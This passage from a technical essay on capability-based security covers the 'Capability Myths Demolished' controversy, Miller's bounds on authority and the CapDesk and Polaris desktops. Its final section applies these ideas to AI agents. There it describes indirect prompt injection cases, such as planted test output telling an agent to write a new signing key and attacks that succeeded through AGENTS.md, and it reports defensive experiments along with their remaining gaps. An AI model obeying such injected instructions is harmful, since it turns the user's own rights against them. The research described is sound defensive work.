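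Miller and Shapiro get the same result with an ordinary program. Cassie, who used a factory to confine Max's calculator, now makes two calculators, Q with secret clearance and Bond with top secret. She connects them through a single variable, giving Q an object that can only write to it and Bond one that can only read it. The variable accepts only whole numbers, so Q can't begin Boebert's attack by sending a capability through it. An analysis that assumes the worst of every program would reject this arrangement, because it would treat Cassie's few lines of code as if they might pass on anything.

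Dan Wallach and colleagues gave a more careful version of the myth in 1997. They recognized that two programs must be able to exchange references before they can share capabilities. But they worried that such programs could then share them without the system's approval, so whoever grants a capability must trust the recipient to take care of it. Miller and colleagues answer that the system's owner can withhold the means of exchange. They are right, but this helps only if the owner controls what the programs can reach from the start. If Bob already has a channel to Ted that carries references, he can pass Ted a capability without approval, as Wallach and colleagues described.

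The confinement and irrevocability myths are true of capabilities as keys, which lack properties E and F. Boebert's conclusion also holds wherever a capability is just a string of bits, as in the operating system Amoeba, because anyone who can send data can then send access. It also applies to remote references in the programming language E. Some systems that use passwords as capabilities have found ways around the problem of data carrying access. A reviewer who sees an access token in a log file or a web address should assume the myths are true of it until somebody shows otherwise.

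### How other researchers received the paper

The USENIX Security conference rejected *Capability Myths Demolished* in 2003. The authors put the rejection online, and Miller (2003), in *Notice of New Thread*, invited a programming mailing list to discuss "our failure to convince, and what we should do about it". By August, Miller and Shapiro had submitted *Paradigm Regained*, which makes much of the same case, to accompany an invited talk at another conference.

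Boebert's comments on the paper appeared in the same online message as the rejection. He described his three-page 1984 paper as "no more than an offhand remark" and thought it mattered historically because it prompted a 1987 paper by Richard Kain and Carl Landwehr. Miller and Shapiro looked in the 1987 paper for a better argument. They report that Kain and Landwehr made essentially the same claims about these systems and supported them only by citing and summarizing Boebert. If so, a good deal of later research relied on Boebert's short paper.

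In 2015, Jerry Leichter wrote on a cryptography mailing list that he liked much of the paper but thought that it "cheats a bit". He complained that it extends capabilities whenever someone says they can't do something, but never extends ACLs in the same way. He recalled that the VMS operating system combined a file's own list with others for the process, the group and the whole system. Bill Frantz replied that the paper uses no extensions, and pointed out that Hydra, the Cambridge CAP computer and KeyKOS were all object-capability systems from the 1970s.

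Frantz is right about the chronology, and Redell's caretaker predates Boebert's attack by ten years. But Leichter is right that the comparison is uneven. The paper judges ACLs on B and C by the systems people had built, while it treats the subtler forms of capabilities as the genuine ones. It mentions even Lampson's proposal for process-level ACLs only in a footnote.

Leichter also thought that the examples had been picked to suit capabilities. *Do capabilities work?* (Leichter 2015) gives one that doesn't suit them, a file that only people working in Area 51 may open. A fixed list of people can't replace this rule, because staff change and the system has to test the condition at the moment of access. Frantz thought a capability system could include such a test. The obvious way would be a caretaker that runs the test on every request, but the caretaker would need to find out who is asking.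 A reference doesn't carry that information, and the person using the reference may have got it from somebody else.

Auditing is harder. After a leak, an investigator wants to know who could have read the file. In a message that Tony Arcieri quoted, Leichter said capabilities were in some ways worse than ACLs for this, but added that organizations with more than a few simple ACLs can't answer such questions either. Another participant, Nico Williams, objected that auditing capabilities means examining the state of whole running systems. Arcieri called this a straw man that ignored confinement and revocation, and recommended the 2003 paper. His reply doesn't answer the objection, because confinement can limit who might have access but doesn't produce a list of who does. *Secure Abstraction with Code Capabilities* acknowledges that its own design has no way to produce such a list.

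Caretakers make it even harder to list who can use an object. Miller and Shapiro discuss a 1984 proposal by Karger and Andrew Herbert to give a security officer a list of everyone with permission to use an object. If Alice has sensibly given Bob a caretaker for Carol rather than direct access, Bob won't be on Carol's list. An ACL also omits people who get a file's contents through somebody on the list, but it gives a quick and complete answer about direct access.

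Peter Gutmann dismissed the whole approach. He wrote that one could also "demolish" the myths about monorails or communism with carefully chosen examples and solutions that don't have to work in practice. This is unfair to KeyKOS and EROS, which people built and ran. *Automatic policy embodiment and enforcement*, a message from within the capability community, makes a milder criticism that is harder to answer. It points out that the examples of revocation and the star property are very small, and that a person had to design each one and know that it enforced the intended policy.

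Rob Meijer, who had spent about a decade trying to use capabilities in real systems, argued that ACLs can express some rules that capabilities can't, but can't necessarily enforce them. His main example is "do not delegate". An administrator can leave Ted off a file's access list, but Bob, who is on it, can still read the file and send Ted the contents. Meijer had expected to find many useful policies that only ACLs could enforce, but came to think that there were few, and probably none in consumer software.

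### Does it matter which model is "true"?

Miller and colleagues call the object-capability model the "true" one because, they say, all known major capability systems use it. Their evidence is weaker than that, since one of the systems they cite is Amoeba, which they had just given as an example of a system where capabilities are bit strings and Boebert's result may hold. The original definition doesn't settle which model is the true one either. Shapiro's *Thinking About Capabilities* (2004) gives the classical definition of a capability, from Dennis and Van Horn, as an object name paired with access rights. Boebert's capabilities fit that description as well as E's do. They differ in how the pairs are transferred, which the definition doesn't cover.

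How one defines "capability" hardly matters for two of the myths. A single capability system that confines programs refutes the claim that none can. KeyKOS is one, and Karger himself explained in his thesis how its factories achieved confinement, eight pages after calling the problem fundamental. Redell's caretaker likewise refutes the claim that no capability system can revoke access. Defending either myth would require arguing that these were not capability systems, which would be a stranger use of the word than Miller's.

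The definition matters more in the dispute over whether capabilities and ACLs are equivalent. If "capabilities" means the rows of an access matrix at one moment, they are equivalent to ACLs, and Miller and colleagues don't deny that the matrix can represent both. They object that such a matrix doesn't describe how a running system behaves.

Later writers have mostly adopted the paper's vocabulary. *Object-Capability as a Means of Permission and Authority in Software Systems* (2019) repeats its conclusion that the myths hold only for the intermediate models, and Rajani and colleagues built their proof around property A. But a buyer can't judge a particular product from the model being called "true". Cal-TSS and Amoeba were both capability systems by the paper's own account, and it would have been risky to assume from the name that they could confine a program. A buyer has to check whether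 a program can pass access to someone it can't reach, and whether it can send access through a channel meant for data.

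## Checking how much authority a program has, from desktops to AI agents

Knowing that a system has all seven properties may not be enough to tell whether a particular program can change a particular file, because that also depends on how the programs between them behave. Miller defines seven sets of access rights that a reviewer might try to calculate, and concludes that one is the best to use.

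### Bounds on permission and authority

Suppose Bob has no reference to an address book, and a reviewer wants to know whether he can ever change it. In one case, Bob holds a reference to a reader, an object that only looks up names for him. In another, he holds a reference to a clerk, an object that adds any entry he asks for. Neither object ever passes on its reference to the book.

| Set | What it contains | Difficulty | Bob with the reader | Bob with the clerk |
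| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current permissions (CP) | Direct rights that programs hold now | trivial | no | no |
| Eventual permissions (EP) | Direct rights that they will ever hold | intractable | no | no |
| Behavior-based bound on permission (BP) | Direct rights they might get, given the known behavior of some programs | "interesting" | no | no |
| Topology-based bound on permission (TP) | Direct rights they might get if every program did its worst | easy | maybe | maybe |
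| Eventual authority (EA) | Effects that they will ever be able to cause | intractable | no | yes |
| Behavior-based bound on authority (BA) | Effects they might cause, given the known behavior of some programs | "interesting" | no | maybe |
| Topology-based bound on authority (TA) | Effects they might cause if every program did its worst | easy | maybe | maybe |

Bob can change the book through the clerk, yet the first three rows give "no". Even a perfect forecast of permissions gets this wrong, because Bob never receives a reference to the book. TP gives "maybe" only because the clerk could pass its reference to him. If Bob and the clerk could exchange only text, TP would also give "no", even though the clerk could still write in the book for him. Miller therefore rates all four permission sets unsafe.

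The other two authority sets both contain EA, the true answer (EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA). Anything missing from BA is also missing from EA, so a reviewer can rely on BA to rule out authority. TA is just as reliable for this but rules out authority less often, since it can't do so even for the harmless reader. BA is the smallest safe set that people can calculate.

It still takes work, because someone has to decide which programs' code to rely on and then establish what that code does. Miller mentions SCOLL, a tool by Fred Spiessens, Yves Jaradin and Peter Van Roy that derives bounds of this kind. The "easy" ratings also depend on the system. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that under some rules for changing permissions, no procedure can always calculate TP. Miller notes, however, that researchers had shown that at least three protection systems do not have this problem.

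### What each cut in authority is worth

Miller estimates the risk from excess authority with a grid, adapting the "attack surface" of Howard, Pincus and Wing. Each row represents a program, and its height is the chance that an attacker corrupts the program. Each column represents an asset, and its width is the damage from abuse of that asset. A cell is filled in if the program has authority over the asset, and the filled area approximates the expected loss.

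Here is an example with invented numbers:

1. Ten programs each have a 1% chance of corruption, and each can reach assets worth 1,000. The expected loss is 10 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 100.
2. A safer desktop limits each program to a fifth of the assets. The loss falls to 10 × 0.01 × 200 = 20.
3. Each program divides its own access among its modules, so that an attacker who corrupts one module reaches only 30% of what the program can reach. The loss falls to 10 × 0.01 × 60 = 6.
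4. The platform that enforces all this has a 0.1% chance of corruption and can reach everything, which adds 0.001 × 1,000 = 1.

The total falls from 101 to 7. The cuts in steps 2 and 3 multiply because modules sit inside programs, and Miller would continue cutting down to single objects. No cut of this kind reduces the platform's share. If the platform were as easy to corrupt as the programs, it would add 10, more than all the programs combined.

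The arithmetic assumes that losses add up. If an attacker can abuse each asset only once, the first figure is closer to 96, because the chance that at least one of ten programs fails is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. More seriously, the arithmetic also assumes that a fifth of the assets holds a fifth of the value. An email program needs the address book and a connection to the outside world, and Miller calls it the worst case he has found among programs ordinary people run. The grid must also record authority, not just permissions.

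Miller offers no real numbers. He writes that the knowledge needed to set the heights and widths is "largely inaccessible" and that he does not yet know how to quantify these issues. His argument is a good reason to expect large savings from restricting access at several levels, but a buyer can't use it to work out how large they will be.

### Three desktop systems

Marc Stiegler was the main developer of three systems that put these ideas into practice. CapDesk is a desktop written in E that runs programs also written in E. When a user double-clicks a file, picks it in a dialog box or drags it onto a program, CapDesk passes the program a reference to that file. The user makes no separate security decision. Solitaire could save its scores this way without any standing right to the player's files.

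Polaris does something similar for unmodified Windows programs. It runs a program such as Excel in a separate user account that starts with little authority. When the user opens a spreadsheet, Polaris gives the account access to that file. Miller reports that Polaris users regularly left macros switched on because they no longer feared their documents. But Polaris can't divide access inside Excel, so every module and macro can reach whatever Excel can. In the invented example, Polaris makes the cut from 100 to 20 but not the cut from 20 to 6.

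Neither system protects a user from programs launched outside it. CapDesk needs all of the user's authority to hand out portions of it, so CapDesk is part of the platform. Miller's thesis describes a user who runs both systems together, though nobody had integrated them at the time.

The DarpaBrowser was a web browser for CapDesk that could use a possibly malicious plug-in to display pages. In 2002, David Wagner and Dean Tribble reviewed the security of E, CapDesk and the browser, with sponsorship from the US defense research agency DARPA. Miller says they found many vulnerabilities and explained the implications, but he doesn't say how many there were or how serious. He calls the browser a proof of concept. Tribble had written papers with Miller, so the review was not wholly independent. The desktop work is good evidence that ordinary user gestures can give programs access, but weak evidence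 that the code enforcing that access was sound.

### AI agents that choose targets by name

In an AI agent, a language model chooses which tools to use, such as a file editor or a payment service, and software called the harness carries out its choices. The agent usually has access to all its tools for the whole session and picks a target by name, much as `cp` does. It also reads files, web pages and messages that other people wrote, and attackers can plant instructions in them, an attack called indirect prompt injection. If the model follows them, the harness becomes a confused deputy, using the user's rights on a target that the attacker named.

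Nobody can tell what a language model will do by reading its code, so a reviewer calculating BA for an agent has to assume the model will do as much harm as it can, and rely only on the ordinary code around it. Three experiments from 2026 tested such code, each using a different kind of capability.

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes CapScope, a system that limits what teams of coding agents can access. Before any agent opens a file, a language model, called separately, reads the user's request and the names of the project's files and predicts what access the task will need. The harness makes that prediction a fixed limit for the whole team. Each agent then gets its own list of rights within the limit, and the harness checks every tool call against the calling agent's list.

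Suppose the user wants to repair some failing tests. One agent runs the tests and another edits the code. An attacker has made the tests print an official-looking notice that a signing key has changed, with a new key to write into a source file. The agent that runs the tests reads the notice and may well obey it, but it doesn't have permission to write files, and the editing agent, which does, hasn't seen the notice.

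CapScope is not an object-capability system, as Bouras and colleagues themselves point out. The AI model writes names, and the harness looks for an entry that covers them. This is the "capabilities as rows" model, so each agent still has ambient authority over everything on its own list.

The trial covered five small Python repairs, with an injection planted in one of five places, such as a source comment or the test output. The researchers ran each combination three times under each of four arrangements, using the model qwen3.5-flash:

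| Arrangement | Attacks that succeeded | Repairs completed | Mean time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full access for every agent | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| A fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One list of rights per task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The fixed list hardly helped, because the attacks used ordinary actions such as running a project script. A list written for the task did better, but at least one agent had to edit the code, so the list let every agent edit it. Most of the improvement came when each agent had its own list.

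CapScope also added a lot of time. Agents often repeated a call after the harness had refused it, and five runs hit the 15-minute limit. Of the seven repairs that failed under CapScope, two failed because the prediction had left out a right the task needed. In two more, the test-running agent worked out the correct edit, but the edit never reached the agent that could make it. The other three had a working fix but ran out of time.

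All three successful attacks came through `AGENTS.md`, a file of project instructions that the harness loads automatically. The coordinating agent is usually the first to read it. Even if that agent can only read, it can request a helper that can write, and injected text can influence that request. Such an agent would pass a check of its permissions but not a check of its BA.

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) uses signed tokens. When the model proposes a call, a policy engine checks the request and issues a token for one kind of action on one resource. A gateway checks the token before the call goes through. The paper's sample token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers a single payment. The tokens resemble keys, except that each works only for one agent in one session, so other agents can't use a stolen copy.

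In a March 2026 mailing-list thread about tokens, *Comparing capability systems* (Karp and Miller, 2026), Miller separated the abstract access-control model from the "implementation substrate". That distinction helps here because you can tell little from a token's signature about how much an agent can do. A token may expire in seconds, but the agent can ask for another, so its authority is everything the policy engine will approve. In one of Suresh and Gao's small scenarios, a version with only time and call limits allowed eight calls before its budget ran out.

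The policy therefore matters more than the token. It can require, for example, that the recipient of a payment appear in the user's request or another trusted source, and not merely in a document that the agent read. Suresh and Gao tested the whole system on two standard collections of injection attacks, with 949 attacked cases from AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent:

| Test and model | Attacks that succeeded, without and with AgentCap | User's task completed under attack, without and with AgentCap |
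| --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 62.2% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 65.4% |

When nobody was attacking, AgentCap lowered task success by 3 to 12 percentage points. Each check took less than a fifth of a millisecond. Some of the remaining attacks only required the agent to write something, which a check on tools can't stop. Others used arguments or data that the policy had failed to mark as sensitive or untrusted.

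These are good results, but Suresh and Gao knew what kinds of work the agents would have to do, which someone deploying a general assistant would not. They wrote the AgentDojo policies from descriptions of the tools and the users' tasks, though they froze the policies before testing and included no rules against particular attacks.

Only the third experiment used object capabilities. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had agents write short programs in a restricted form of the language Scala instead of calling tools directly. A program can open a file only through a capability, which is an ordinary value in the program. The compiler records in each value's type which capabilities the value can use, and rejects unsafe programs before they run. For instance, a program given access to a folder for one block of code can't save that access for later.

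The same method protects secrets. The system wraps a secret file's contents in an object that accepts only functions holding no capabilities. Such a function can shorten or translate the text but can't send it anywhere, and the result stays wrapped. If the agent prints the result, the user sees the text and the agent sees asterisks. A separate, trusted model can summarize the secret under the same rules. The design differs from Miller's in allowing global names that carry authority. Odersky and colleagues argue that this is safe once types record which code uses them.

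They ran 131 trials per model with this protection and 131 without it, and checked whether secrets appeared in the agent's output. No secrets leaked with the protection on, but without it Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. Only 3 of those 13 leaks came from injected text, although injections made up 120 of each model's 131 trials. The rest came from users who asked for the secrets outright or pretended to be entitled to them. The results are therefore better evidence that the protection works against dishonest users than that it works against injections, since the unprotected models resisted most injections. In a separate test on AgentDojo, the system blocked every injection but one.

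Agents performed about as well when they wrote typed programs. On simulated customer-service tasks, three models scored between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points higher than with ordinary tool calls. On a set of real software bugs, MiniMax M2.5 fixed 41.7% with typed programs and 43.3% without them. In the customer-service tests, agents had to retry at most 8% of their programs, and compiling usually took under a second. The guarantee applies only within the language, so if an agent may start an outside program, the compiler can't control what that program does. An agent could also still leak information through timing.

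### Least authority for an open-ended task

All three systems need somebody to say what the agent may do. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues argue that this is much harder for agents than for ordinary software. A phone app's developer knows its purpose and can list the permissions it needs, whereas an agent has only a request in everyday language, and the next request may be quite different.

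Their example is a user who tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a website for managing software projects. The only access the agent needs to the user's account is to open that page and write in its comment box. Nobody could have written a policy granting exactly those rights before the request arrived. Then the user asks for a summary of the same issue. The system could erase the agent's memory and work out a new policy, but the agent would lose what it had learned. If the system keeps the memory, it has to choose new rights while text from the page, possibly written by an attacker, still influences the model.

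The task can also change for good reasons. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent summarizing issue 745 might find that the issue depends on another and sensibly read that one too. An injected instruction changes the agent's plan in the same way. Telling the legitimate change from the injected one requires knowing where the instruction came from and how far it extends the task.

Desktop programs had this same problem, as with Solitaire and its score file. CapDesk solved it by giving a program access to a file when the user chose that file. Several researchers propose a similar approach for agents, with access that ends when the task does.

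In *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026) treat the user's selected files, named destinations and explicit approvals as the outer limit on an agent's authority. A language model proposes short-lived grants within that limit, and ordinary code checks them. Each part of a grant must come from the right kind of source. If a user asks an agent to extract tables from a PDF and report them in a named project, text in the PDF can fill a spreadsheet but can't change which project receives the report.

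In replays of 3,746 security-sensitive events from existing tests, the checker accepted nothing unsafe. It also covered all 3,813 harmless actions in a separate comparison. When Zheng and colleagues treated all sources alike, the checker accepted 94% of the events it should have refused, so much of its accuracy depends on separating them. But replaying events is an easier test than facing a live attacker. The researchers have not yet measured attack success from start to finish, the delay the system adds, or the effect of attacks aimed at the checker's labels.

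*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) combines lasting capabilities with a ceiling on authority for the current task. An agent may do only what both allow, so a broad right to a folder doesn't widen a narrow task, and a generous ceiling grants no access by itself. Human approval can't replace a missing capability. The main evaluation found no unauthorized effects and no wrongful refusals in 119 checks of each kind. Zhang does not claim that the system eliminates prompt injection, and the ceiling limits later grants only if the operator writes one.

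Task-scoped grants answer the objection well when the user picks a file or names a project. They work less well for a request such as "find out why sales fell and fix it", which designates almost nothing. Either a model has to guess the limits, as in CapScope, or the agent has to ask the user. Odersky and colleagues warn that people tire of such questions and start to ignore them. CapScope can ask the user to approve one extra right at a time, but Bouras and colleagues switched this feature off for their trial, so their results don't show how often users would have had to answer or how often they would have answered wrongly.
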